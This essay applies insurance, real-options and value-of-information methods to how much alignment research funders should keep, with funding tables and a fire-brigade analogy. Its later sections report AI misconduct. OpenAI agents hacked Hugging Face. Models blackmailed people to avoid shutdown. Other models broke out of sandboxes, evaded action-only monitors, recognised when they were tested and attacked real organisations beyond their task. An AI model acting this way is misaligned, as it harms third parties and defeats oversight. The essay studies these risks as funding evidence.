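# How Much Alignment Research to Keep Funded Once Training Appears to Work: Insurance and Real-Options Methods

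## The decision and the three methods applied to it

Alignment research is technical work on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, and on finding out whether they do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A developer, a user and a government may want different things from the same system, so whose intentions count is an open question. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a simpler definition that is enough for a budget decision, in which a system is aligned if it does what its developers want. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

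Some alignment researchers study the internal workings of models (interpretability). Others look for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors (scalable oversight), deliberately create misaligned models to study the misalignment (model organisms), or design safeguards to limit the harm a misaligned model could do (control). Companies, governments and foundations fund this research, but it receives much less money than work on making AI more capable.

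Training appears to work when models behave as intended in tests and in everyday use, though nobody has proof that more capable successors will do the same. Several researchers think the field has roughly reached this point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), saw models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, though too slowly to match the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagrees, describing models that oversell their work and claim to have finished when they have not. A funder convinced by that description has little to decide yet and keeps funding the research, but the decision becomes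 difficult for one who finds the more favorable assessments credible.

### What the funder can do

Such a funder can keep the whole programme, keep part of it, or close it and restart later if the need arises.

Individual researchers already face a version of this choice. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he urged Anthropic's researchers to carry on and "the rest of us" to do something else, adding that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit at once. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment is working but expected the problem to get substantially harder. The two men hold similar views of today's models, so their disagreement about who should keep working on alignment is about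 how to prepare for a future neither can observe.

*Standing capacity* means the researchers, tools, computing power for experiments and institutions that funders keep paying for when they see no pressing problem. A *reversal* is the arrival of credible evidence that alignment is hard after earlier evidence had suggested it was easy. It may come well before any damage. For instance, researchers might find that a standard training method produces models that hide their aims from testers. The *rebuild lag* is the time a reduced field needs to regain the strength to respond to a reversal. *Warning time* is the time between the reversal and the moment when the research must be ready. If the rebuild lag is longer than the warning time, the difference is unprepared time, and most of the harm from cutting the research too early occurs during this time.

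### Why a best guess does not settle it

The argument that money should go elsewhere because alignment is probably easy has some merit. Barak considers society's lack of readiness for AI the worst news of all, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that even well-aligned systems do not ensure the safety of society. Money spent on maintaining alignment research capacity addresses neither problem.

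But "probably easy" leaves out how likely the alternative is and how bad it would be. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, as Transformer reported. At both times survival was at least as likely as extinction on his figures. A funder who looked only at the likelier outcome would therefore have treated the old estimate and the new one almost alike, although the danger had fallen by a factor of five or more. The same funder would also ignore the remaining 5%, which Transformer rightly calls far from small when the loss is everyone. (Dalrymple's figure is a probability of extinction. The chance of a reversal is a different quantity, and the one cannot stand in for the other.)

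The good evidence also comes from favourable conditions. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman. Hubinger explains that a person who can read and judge a record of what a model did can find a fault and correct it. This check fails once the work is too complex for that person to follow. More good results from models that people can check therefore raise confidence mostly in models of that kind.

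Closing a research program is also hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A funder faces a similar dilemma but can choose any level of funding between none and the full budget.

### Insurance, real options and the value of information

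A household pays for home insurance every year though it expects not to need it. The premium is reasonable if it is less than the expected loss it covers (the size of the loss times its probability), and a cautious household will pay somewhat more. A funder can treat standing capacity the same way, with the yearly cost as the premium and the expected loss that a ready field would avert after a reversal as the return. An insurer compensates for a loss after it happens, whereas a ready research field reduces the loss itself, which economists call self-insurance. The method helps a funder decide how much capacity to support, because the funder can keep adding capacity until another million dollars averts less than a million dollars of expected loss.

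A real option is the right, without the obligation, to expand, shrink, suspend or close an activity later. A funder who keeps a programme running this year can still close it next year, or enlarge it if the news is bad, but closing it now gives up much of that freedom because the staff take other jobs. Real-options methods estimate the value of this lost freedom, which the accounts don't show. The online essay *When is AI safety research harmful* makes a similar argument that stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one, so doubt about its worth is a reason to continue. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because people who earn their living from a programme make it hard to stop, especially when outsiders cannot judge the work. This is a good objection, because the right to close later has value only if the funder would use it.

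Sometimes the funder can buy better evidence before choosing. The value of information is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the funder knew a test's result first. A test has no value for this decision if no result would change the budget, even if the science is interesting. A modest experiment with a fair chance of preventing a mistaken closure may be worth many times its price. A test's reliability matters as much as its relevance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that one Claude model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A funder should pay little for results like these, even when they are reassuring.

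The methods overlap, even though each produces its own dollar figure. Keeping a programme running is valuable partly because it allows a response to what tests reveal in the meantime. Adding the option value to the value of the tests therefore counts some of the same benefit twice.

### A town with few fires

All three methods use the same three inputs: the probability of a reversal, the time needed to rebuild compared with the warning time, and the damage if the field is unprepared. The example of a fire brigade shows how each input affects the answer.

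A hypothetical town has had hardly any fires for ten years, and its council is considering closing the full-time brigade, which costs $1m a year. The example ignores the occasional chimney fire and considers only the risk that a company announces a chemical works on the edge of town, which would be the reversal. The works would take two years to build, which is the warning time, but the town would need three years to recruit, equip and train a new brigade. The works would therefore operate for one year with nobody competent to fight a fire there, and the expected damage over that year is $30m. If the chance of an announcement is 5% in any year, closing the brigade costs the town an expected $1.5m (5% of $30m) for each year it stays closed. That is more than the brigade costs, so the council should keep it. The table changes one input at a time. All the figures are invented.

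| Case | Chance of announcement per year | Rebuild lag | Years unprepared | Damage per unprepared year | Expected loss per year of closure | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% | 3 years | 1 | $30m | $1.5m | Keep |
| Announcement less likely | 2% | 3 years | 1 | $30m | $0.6m | Close |
| Faster rebuilding | 5% | 2 years | 0 | $30m | $0 | Close |
| Slower rebuilding | 5% | 4 years | 2 | $30m | $3.0m | Keep |
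| Less dangerous works | 5% | 3 years | 1 | $10m | $0.5m | Close |

Halving either the probability or the damage halves the expected loss. The rebuild lag matters only beyond two years, when every extra month adds to the expected loss. If the lag is shorter, the new brigade is ready before the works opens, so the council could responsibly close the station however dangerous the chemicals are.

The council could also keep an on-call crew of trained part-timers who have other jobs and come when called. Suppose the crew costs $0.3m a year and preserves enough skill and equipment to cut the rebuild lag to two years. The town would avoid the whole $1.5m loss for less than a third of the price of the full-time brigade. If the crew cuts the lag only to two and a half years, half an unprepared year remains, with an expected loss of $0.75m. Adding the crew's cost brings the total to $1.05m, slightly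 more than the full-time brigade costs. The case for keeping part of a research field likewise depends on how much of the rebuild lag that part would remove.

English fire services have faced this choice. *State of Fire and Rescue 2019*, by the official inspectorate HMICFRS, notes that on-call firefighters mostly crew stations with less demand, where a full-time crew may not be good value. In 2013 Knight reviewed the whole system for the government in *Facing the future*. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Facing the Future* (2013), written for its members, reports that he found incidents had fallen by 40% in a decade while spending and firefighter numbers had stayed about the same. He concluded that authorities "spend to their budgets, not to their risk", and estimated that raising the on-call share of firefighters by ten points, to 40%, could save up to £123m a year.

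The cuts did come, and Personnel Today later reported that the number of frontline firefighters in the United Kingdom had fallen 19% since 2010, at a time when the number of fires in England was up 10%. This shows that demand can grow again after a long decline, when the staff have already gone. It doesn't settle whether the cuts were a mistake, because even a smaller service may have had crews to spare.

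The council's arithmetic leaves out how householders respond to the size of the fire brigade. Orszag and Stiglitz (2002), in *Optimal Fire Departments*, modelled a town planner who minimises the total cost of houses, fires and the brigade, while householders decide how fireproof to make their homes. Fire spreads, so a careless householder endangers the neighbours, and householders invest less in safety the better the brigade is. At the brigade's best size in the model, enlarging it always looks worthwhile if householders' behaviour is held fixed, but the planner doesn't enlarge it because householders would respond by building less safely. Alignment funders could face the same effect if AI companies cut their own safety work because they knew someone else was paying for a reserve. A calculation that treats the companies' behaviour as fixed would then overvalue the reserve.

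Councils and foundations are left to fund some services because private firms cannot supply them at a profit. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that society may do well to subsidise such services when people need them rarely and unpredictably and nobody can bring them back after closure. Zeckhauser, in *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences*, observed that people could predict their own demand for fire-fighting only if they knew whether their house would catch fire. Krashinsky (1987), in *Option Demand Revisited*, objected to Weisbrod's reasoning that the option of buying a service later would have no separate value if sellers could charge each customer exactly what the service was worth to that customer. Krashinsky still kept the idea, because sellers cannot do that and people who benefit without paying have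 little reason to start. Alignment research fits this description well, since its benefits would reach people who never paid for it.

### The two worked examples

The calculations from here on use two imaginary funders. In the sizing example, a funder with a yearly alignment budget of $500m asks how much of it to keep. It can keep any share, from none to all, so the example relies mostly on insurance reasoning. In the keep-or-close example, a funder asks whether to continue a single programme that costs $300m a year. Timing matters more here, because the funder could close the programme next year instead of this year, but may not be able to reopen it quickly.

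All the figures in both examples are invented, including the budgets, probabilities and losses. They are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A reader who thinks a reversal is more likely, or that rebuilding would be faster, can put in other values and see whether the answer changes.

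## Working out what research would continue without the funder

When a funder stops paying for alignment research, some of the work ends and some continues because others pay for it. *Counterfactual capacity* is the research that others would pay for. The funder should subtract it before deciding how much of the rest to keep, because the decision affects only the work that would otherwise end.

### Choosing a unit

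Dollars are the natural unit for a budget, but the same sum can support very different numbers of researchers. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, describes a $160m grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The forecasting firm FutureSearch puts Resolution's target at 40 to 80 staff within two years, which works out at $2m to $4m per planned post. Some of the grant presumably pays for computing, and it may last several years. The training organisation BlueDot Impact has spent $5.7m on 95 grants to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, about $59,000 each.

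Counting researcher-years avoids this problem and suits the later question of how fast a field could regrow, but it leaves out the cost of experiments, some of which need chips more than people. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra safety work must take compute from one of the other two. Outsiders can supply a little compute. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits of up to $50,000 per grant. But credits don't cover salaries, and a donor cannot make a company move its own chips to safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research. If governments adopted it, funders could count on at least that share.

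The simplest course is to do the subtraction in dollars, list donated compute separately, and check how many researchers the result implies.

### Who pays now

The most recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grants platform Manifund last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | Source of its money or role | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
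| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools gifts from over a dozen donors | not listed | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m |
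| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Four smaller funders | Various | about $7m | about $33m |

The rows add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026.

Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money is counted twice, though it doubts the double counting changes the overall picture. For instance, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Moskovitz funds much of Coefficient Giving's work and $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Other donors' money can overlap too, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports directing over $200m, across all causes, from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

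An overlap that is small in total can still be large for a single research group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several principal supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records $28.7m in grants over three years from Coefficient Giving alone. If Coefficient Giving had relied on the other supporters to replace its funding, it would have badly overestimated what FAR.AI could do without it.

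The totals also cover much more than alignment. Coefficient Giving's $409m for 2025 covers everything in two of its funds. Its own figure for technical safety, security and building the field is $351m. MATS's page for research fellowship applicants, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, attributes just over $150m to the technical safety team. The OpenAI Foundation's $250m includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and by November the foundation had not published a list of those grants.

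Commitments and announcements can also overstate annual funding. Coefficient Giving's grant of more than $70m to Redwood Research covers two years, or about $35m a year. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20m a year for AI safety, but Manifund says this money seems not to have materialised.

The table omits government programmes and the AI companies' own research. The companies' joint giving is small. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with philanthropists at just over $10m in total. Manifund reports that the fund appears to be winding down. The companies' in-house teams matter far more. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that companies increasingly do safety research that universities might once have done.

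*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice as many as in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The two counts overlap because the 600 already includes company teams. Olson's count also doesn't define "safety", so some of the 373 may do no alignment research.

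### What companies would pay for anyway

One argument from 2026 is that companies have commercial reasons to do safety work, because it protects their brands and heads off lawsuits and regulation. A profit-seeking company will therefore add safety work until the last dollar spent on it earns as much as the last dollar spent on capability. If outsiders supply similar work, the company reaches that point sooner and spends less of its own money.

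Let C be the company's spending on some kind of safety work and G the outside spending on the same kind. The commercial benefit B depends on the total, C + G, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If another dollar of capability work earns v, the company chooses C so that

B′(C + G) = v,

where B′ is the benefit of one more dollar of safety work. This condition fixes the total, so every extra dollar of G lowers C by a dollar. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company wants $100m of such work and donors supply $30m. The company spends $70m. If the donors leave, it spends $100m and the amount of research does not change. The donors have in effect given the company $30m for other purposes, quite possibly for capability research. Outside money begins to add something only after it passes $100m and the company has nothing left to withdraw.

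Published research fits this picture fairly well. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about improving training from human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Interpretability made up 24%. Only two papers were on building systems that are safe by design, one was on deliberately misaligned models, and none were on the risks of many AI systems interacting. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,178 papers from companies and universities and finds that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing before release. An alignment funder should therefore expect more overlap with companies than, say, a funder of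 research on medical misinformation.

Dollar-for-dollar replacement is still an extreme case, because it requires the company to see outside work as a perfect substitute for its own and to respond quickly when that work disappears. A company that takes over a line of research may also keep the results to itself. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons it might, including that publishing would help competitors. A method known only inside one company is worth much less to the field than a published one, even if both cost the same.

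Some research also has little commercial value to begin with. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to a language model to competing businesses. The company may underinvest in safety because it cannot charge its customers for the full benefit. The paper covers only everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophic risks. A company's incentive to prevent catastrophes is probably weaker still, since much of the loss would fall on people who are not its customers. But underinvestment alone does not justify outside funding. In the $100m example, society might need $300m of research, and the first $30m from donors would still only displace company spending. Donors do better to fund work that the company would not have bought at any likely price.

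The amount of alignment research that companies want is not stable either. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left. A funder who had counted that team as permanent would have had to revise its estimate of how much research would continue without its money.

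### Whether visible failures bring in more money

A related claim in the same argument is that when an AI system fails visibly, companies, governments and donors worry more and put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, the worry fades and the effort falls back. On this view, research that prevents visible failures also prevents the alarm that would have made others act, so it may add little to total safety effort and could even reduce it.

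A recent case supports the first half of the cycle. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behavior (OpenAI, 2026). The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes tighter security, closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning and faster work on alignment during training. The plan has no published budget, and a good part of it concerns network security, but it moves in the direction the thermostat argument predicts.

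The evidence that effort falls when failures are rare is weaker. At least one large funder increased its support without waiting for a disaster. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to technical safety and related work between 2024 and 2025, well before the Hugging Face incident, and cites rapid progress in AI among its reasons for urgency.

Much alignment research also finds failures and makes them public. Redwood Research, which depends on philanthropic money, helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. If its funders had withdrawn a year earlier, outsiders might have learned less about what went wrong, and the alarm might have been weaker. The claim is strongest against research that only suppresses minor faults in current products, since companies have good reason to pay for that work themselves.

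The argument's weakest point is its assumption that failures become visible while they are still small. An AI system that behaved well until nobody could correct it would give no useful warning, so others would not raise their spending in time. A funder of standing capacity would most want to have kept research on exactly that kind of system. Letting smaller failures happen for publicity would also harm the people they affected. A funder can get some of the same benefit with less harm by publishing demonstrations of failures in the laboratory.

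The money that a reversal would attract doesn't count as research capacity that would exist today without the funder. It would arrive after the reversal, and the researchers it paid for would still need time to become useful.

### Whether other donors would stay

Small funders can leave without much disruption. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 with about $3.7m left. It set aside $2.8m for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which also took over its open applications, and gave the remainder to a successor fund. No other funder could absorb Coefficient Giving's portfolio in the same way. The other funders in the table together expect to give about $850m in 2026, and they already have plans for that money. They would also need people to choose the grants, and Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own expansion.

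Some funders hand a programme to another organisation but keep paying for it. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving passed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Listing BlueDot as the programme's funder would hide the fact that the money comes from Coefficient Giving.

Other donors might also cut their budgets at the same time. They read the same papers, so reassuring results that tempt one funder to leave will tempt the rest. Many also have fortunes tied to AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says the next wave of safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed. One commenter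 shared an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude and thought the true chance was, if anything, higher. Even at 10%, a funder should not assume that all the money in the 2026 column will still be available in 2028.

### Which research would survive

Training from human feedback is the most likely to continue, because companies need it to make products that people want to use. In-house testing and protection against misuse should mostly continue too, for legal and reputational reasons. Interpretability research could continue both at companies, which publish a lot of it, and at universities, where Delaney and colleagues note that academics can improve its methods without access to the largest models.

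It is harder to tell whether control research would continue without the funder. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to mid-2024, yet OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident includes confining models and monitoring their reasoning, which amount to control measures. Companies will probably build such safeguards themselves, but they have less reason to pay outsiders to try to break them. Independent testing presents the same difficulty, since a company cannot replace it with its own staff, and money from the OpenAI Foundation would be an awkward substitute when the model being tested is OpenAI's.

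Delaney and colleagues expected companies to go on neglecting deliberately misaligned models, interactions among many AI systems, and safety by design. That forecast is already partly out of date, because in 2026 Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a call for research on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10m across all the funders. The sum is small and partly philanthropic, so the research remains fragile, but the change shows why a funder should review the ranking every year or so. Theoretical work with no near-term product is probably the most likely to end when its donor leaves.

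### Estimating counterfactual capacity

A funder can reach a usable estimate in five steps.

1. List current spending by kind of research, dividing each multi-year grant by the years it covers, and note how many researchers it supports.
2. Look up each large grantee's other supporters and trace their money to the original donor. Manifund's Trace database helps, although Manifund cautions that AI assigns most of its subject labels and that some fund totals are guesses. Asking the grantee what it would cut is often better.
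3. For each kind of research, estimate the share that others would take over within a year, assuming they have seen the same reassuring evidence.
4. Lower that share if the replacement work would stay secret or lose its independence.
5. Multiply the spending on each kind by the share that nobody would replace, and add up the results. Then repeat with a higher and a lower share wherever the estimate is shaky.

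The table applies these steps to the funder in the sizing example. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of research | Yearly spending | Share others would replace | Spending nobody would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and robustness | $100m | 80% | $20m |
| Interpretability and evaluations | $200m | 30% | $140m |
| Control and misaligned test models | $200m | 10% | $180m |
| Theory and safety by design | $160m | 0% | $160m |
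| Total | $660m | | $500m |

This funder spends $660m a year, and others would replace $160m of that if it stopped. The remaining $500m is the alignment budget in the sizing example. The second row, interpretability and evaluation work, most needs checking because the sum is large and the share others would replace is hard to judge. If that share were 60% instead of 30%, the alignment budget would fall to $440m.

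## Estimating the chance that the good evidence reverses

An alignment funder has to estimate the yearly chance of a reversal from its own beliefs. Nobody has yet built the systems it worries about, so it has no record like the one a town council can consult on how often companies build chemical works. The funder's beliefs must be consistent with one another, and that requirement alone rules out many of the figures it might pick.

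### Hardness, visibility and the yearly chance

Alignment is *hard*, as the term is used here, if the training methods that work on today's models would fail on much more capable ones. A funder who is 90% sure that these methods would keep working puts the probability that alignment is hard at 10%. This is different from the yearly chance of a reversal. A 10% yearly chance would imply a 52% chance of a reversal within seven years, which seems too high for someone who thinks alignment is probably easy.

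The estimate still needs visibility, the probability that convincing evidence appears in time to act on it if alignment is hard. Suppose the funder thinks such evidence would appear within seven years in four out of five hard cases (an invented figure, like the others here). If alignment is hard in ten out of 100 futures, the evidence reverses in eight of those ten, and the problem stays hidden in the other two. Alarming evidence can also appear when alignment is easy, perhaps because a test was faulty or a frightening failure had a simple fix. If that happens in eight more futures, the funder faces a reversal in 16 out of 100, and half of them are false alarms. Over seven years, this is equivalent to a constant annual probability of about 2.5%.

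False alarms also affect the damage estimate. A field that is unprepared for a false alarm loses little, so a funder should estimate the damage from a reversal as an average over real reversals and false alarms.

### The limit that consistent beliefs impose

Calculating the probability of a reversal requires a threshold for what counts as one. Here, a reversal occurs when the probability the funder assigns to alignment being hard reaches 50%.

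A consistent credence should not be expected to rise or fall on average. Someone who expects to be at 15% next year, averaging over all the news that might arrive, already has reason to be at 15% today. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that the average of its possible future values equals its present value. In *Étude critique de la notion de collectif* (1939), Jean Ville proved that a martingale that starts at p and never falls below zero has at most a p/c chance of ever reaching a higher level c, a result now known as Ville's inequality.

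The reasoning is short. Let q be the chance that the credence ever reaches c, and suppose the funder stops updating as soon as it does. In the futures where this happens, the final credence is at least c. In all the others it is at least zero. The average over all futures is therefore at least q × c. Since that average must still equal p,

q × c ≤ p, and so q ≤ p/c.

A funder whose credence starts at 10% can have at most a 20% chance of it ever reaching 50%. The sizing example uses this starting credence and a 3% chance of a reversal in each of seven years. The chance of seven years without a reversal is 0.97⁷, or 81%, which leaves a 19% chance of a reversal, just within the limit. An eighth year at 3% would raise the total to nearly 22%, and the funder's beliefs would then be inconsistent.

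| Credence today that alignment is hard | Credence that counts as a reversal | Highest chance of ever reaching it | Highest steady yearly chance over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 80% | 12.5% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% | 7.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 12.3% |

So 3% is close to the highest rate that a funder at 10% can justify, and using it favours keeping capacity. If 19% of futures reach a credence of 50%, the average stays at 10% only if the credence in the other 81% falls to about 0.5%. Seven years without a reversal would then have to leave the funder almost certain that alignment is easy. A funder who expects to keep some doubt, because some hard cases might stay hidden, needs a lower rate. If only a share v of hard cases becomes visible in the period, the limit falls to v × p/c, which gives the 16% of the earlier example when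 v is four fifths. The sizing example keeps 3% as a round figure near the top of the range.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) gives a related result on how much a credence should move in total. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the credence, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is largest when the credence p is 50%. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A funder with a credence of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, so the credence's future movement should average no more than 0.09.

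A funder might go from 10% to 40% after a bad incident, back to 10% after a reassuring model release, and up to 40% again. The movement in its credence is already 0.27, and it is less certain than when it began. One such history could be bad luck. But a funder who keeps a dated record of its credences and often finds this pattern is probably overreacting to news, in which case its credence will cross 50% more often than the p/c limit allows.

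### Hard cases that stay hidden

If alignment is hard and nobody finds out, the good evidence never reverses. Apollo Research (2026) describes how a system that can deceive people and recognise tests might look harmless in every evaluation and behave differently once in use. This happens in two of the 100 imagined futures above. If we multiply the chance of a reversal by the loss from being unprepared, we count no loss in those two futures, although they could easily be the worst of all.

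Standing research capacity can still help when a problem is hidden. Researchers who look for concealed problems may find one. Other safeguards limit what any model can do, so they work even if nobody has diagnosed the fault. Economists call spending that makes a loss less likely *self-protection*, as distinct from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. The reversal calculation leaves out self-protection, so it undervalues a research programme that does a lot of detection.

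Better detection raises the yearly chance of a reversal, and cutting detection lowers it. An increase from better detection is good news, because the problems being found already existed. A funder that closes a detection programme and then sees several years without a reversal learns less from those years than it would have with the programme running.

### The evidence in late 2026

The case for easy alignment rests largely on how quickly models have improved. Jan Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* relies on automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another scores the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on these audits between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Small amounts of targeted training also reduced one worrying class of behaviour, which included blackmailing people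 to avoid being shut down, to "essentially 0". Earlier in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about the problem to write an internal memo, which he now thinks aged badly.

A similar improvement followed in 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos is the version of Anthropic's strongest model for approved users in cybersecurity and biomedical research, and the public version, Fable, is the same model with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic tested how often its models reach outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can access. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

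The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has also reported encouraging results. It found no model that sabotaged research unprompted. When AISI placed models partway through a sabotage attempt, the earlier Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

All these figures depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. In 96% of episodes in one AISI test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese technology site's account of the institute's findings. Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. Its investigators looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a particular choice, as the critique *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,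 2026) notes. They found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published little on whether this awareness made the model behave better, worse or about the same.

Leike describes an older case in which Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests. The resulting model was less suspicious and also less misaligned, whereas one would expect it to be more misaligned if it had behaved well only because it suspected a test. But that model was much weaker than the newer ones, for which the question remains open. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether recent models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being watched.

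Models are also getting harder to monitor. Most monitors read a model's actions, its written reasoning or both. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of episodes, but 45% of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical paper (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than expected.

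Fewer unprompted violations are a reason to lower the probability that alignment is hard, while weaker monitoring lowers the probability that anyone would notice if it were. Both trends reduce the yearly chance of a reversal, but only the first suggests that the risk is lower. A funder who tracked only the reversal rate would mistake weaker monitoring for a reduction in risk.

### Two incidents

Two events in the summer of 2026 gave the clearest evidence against easy alignment. In one, during AISI's own cybersecurity testing, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). A plausible explanation is that the model thought the people were part of a simulation, and its reasoning often included that claim.

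In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation and found the model's excuse weak. Its reasons for thinking the people were not real were invalid, and it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

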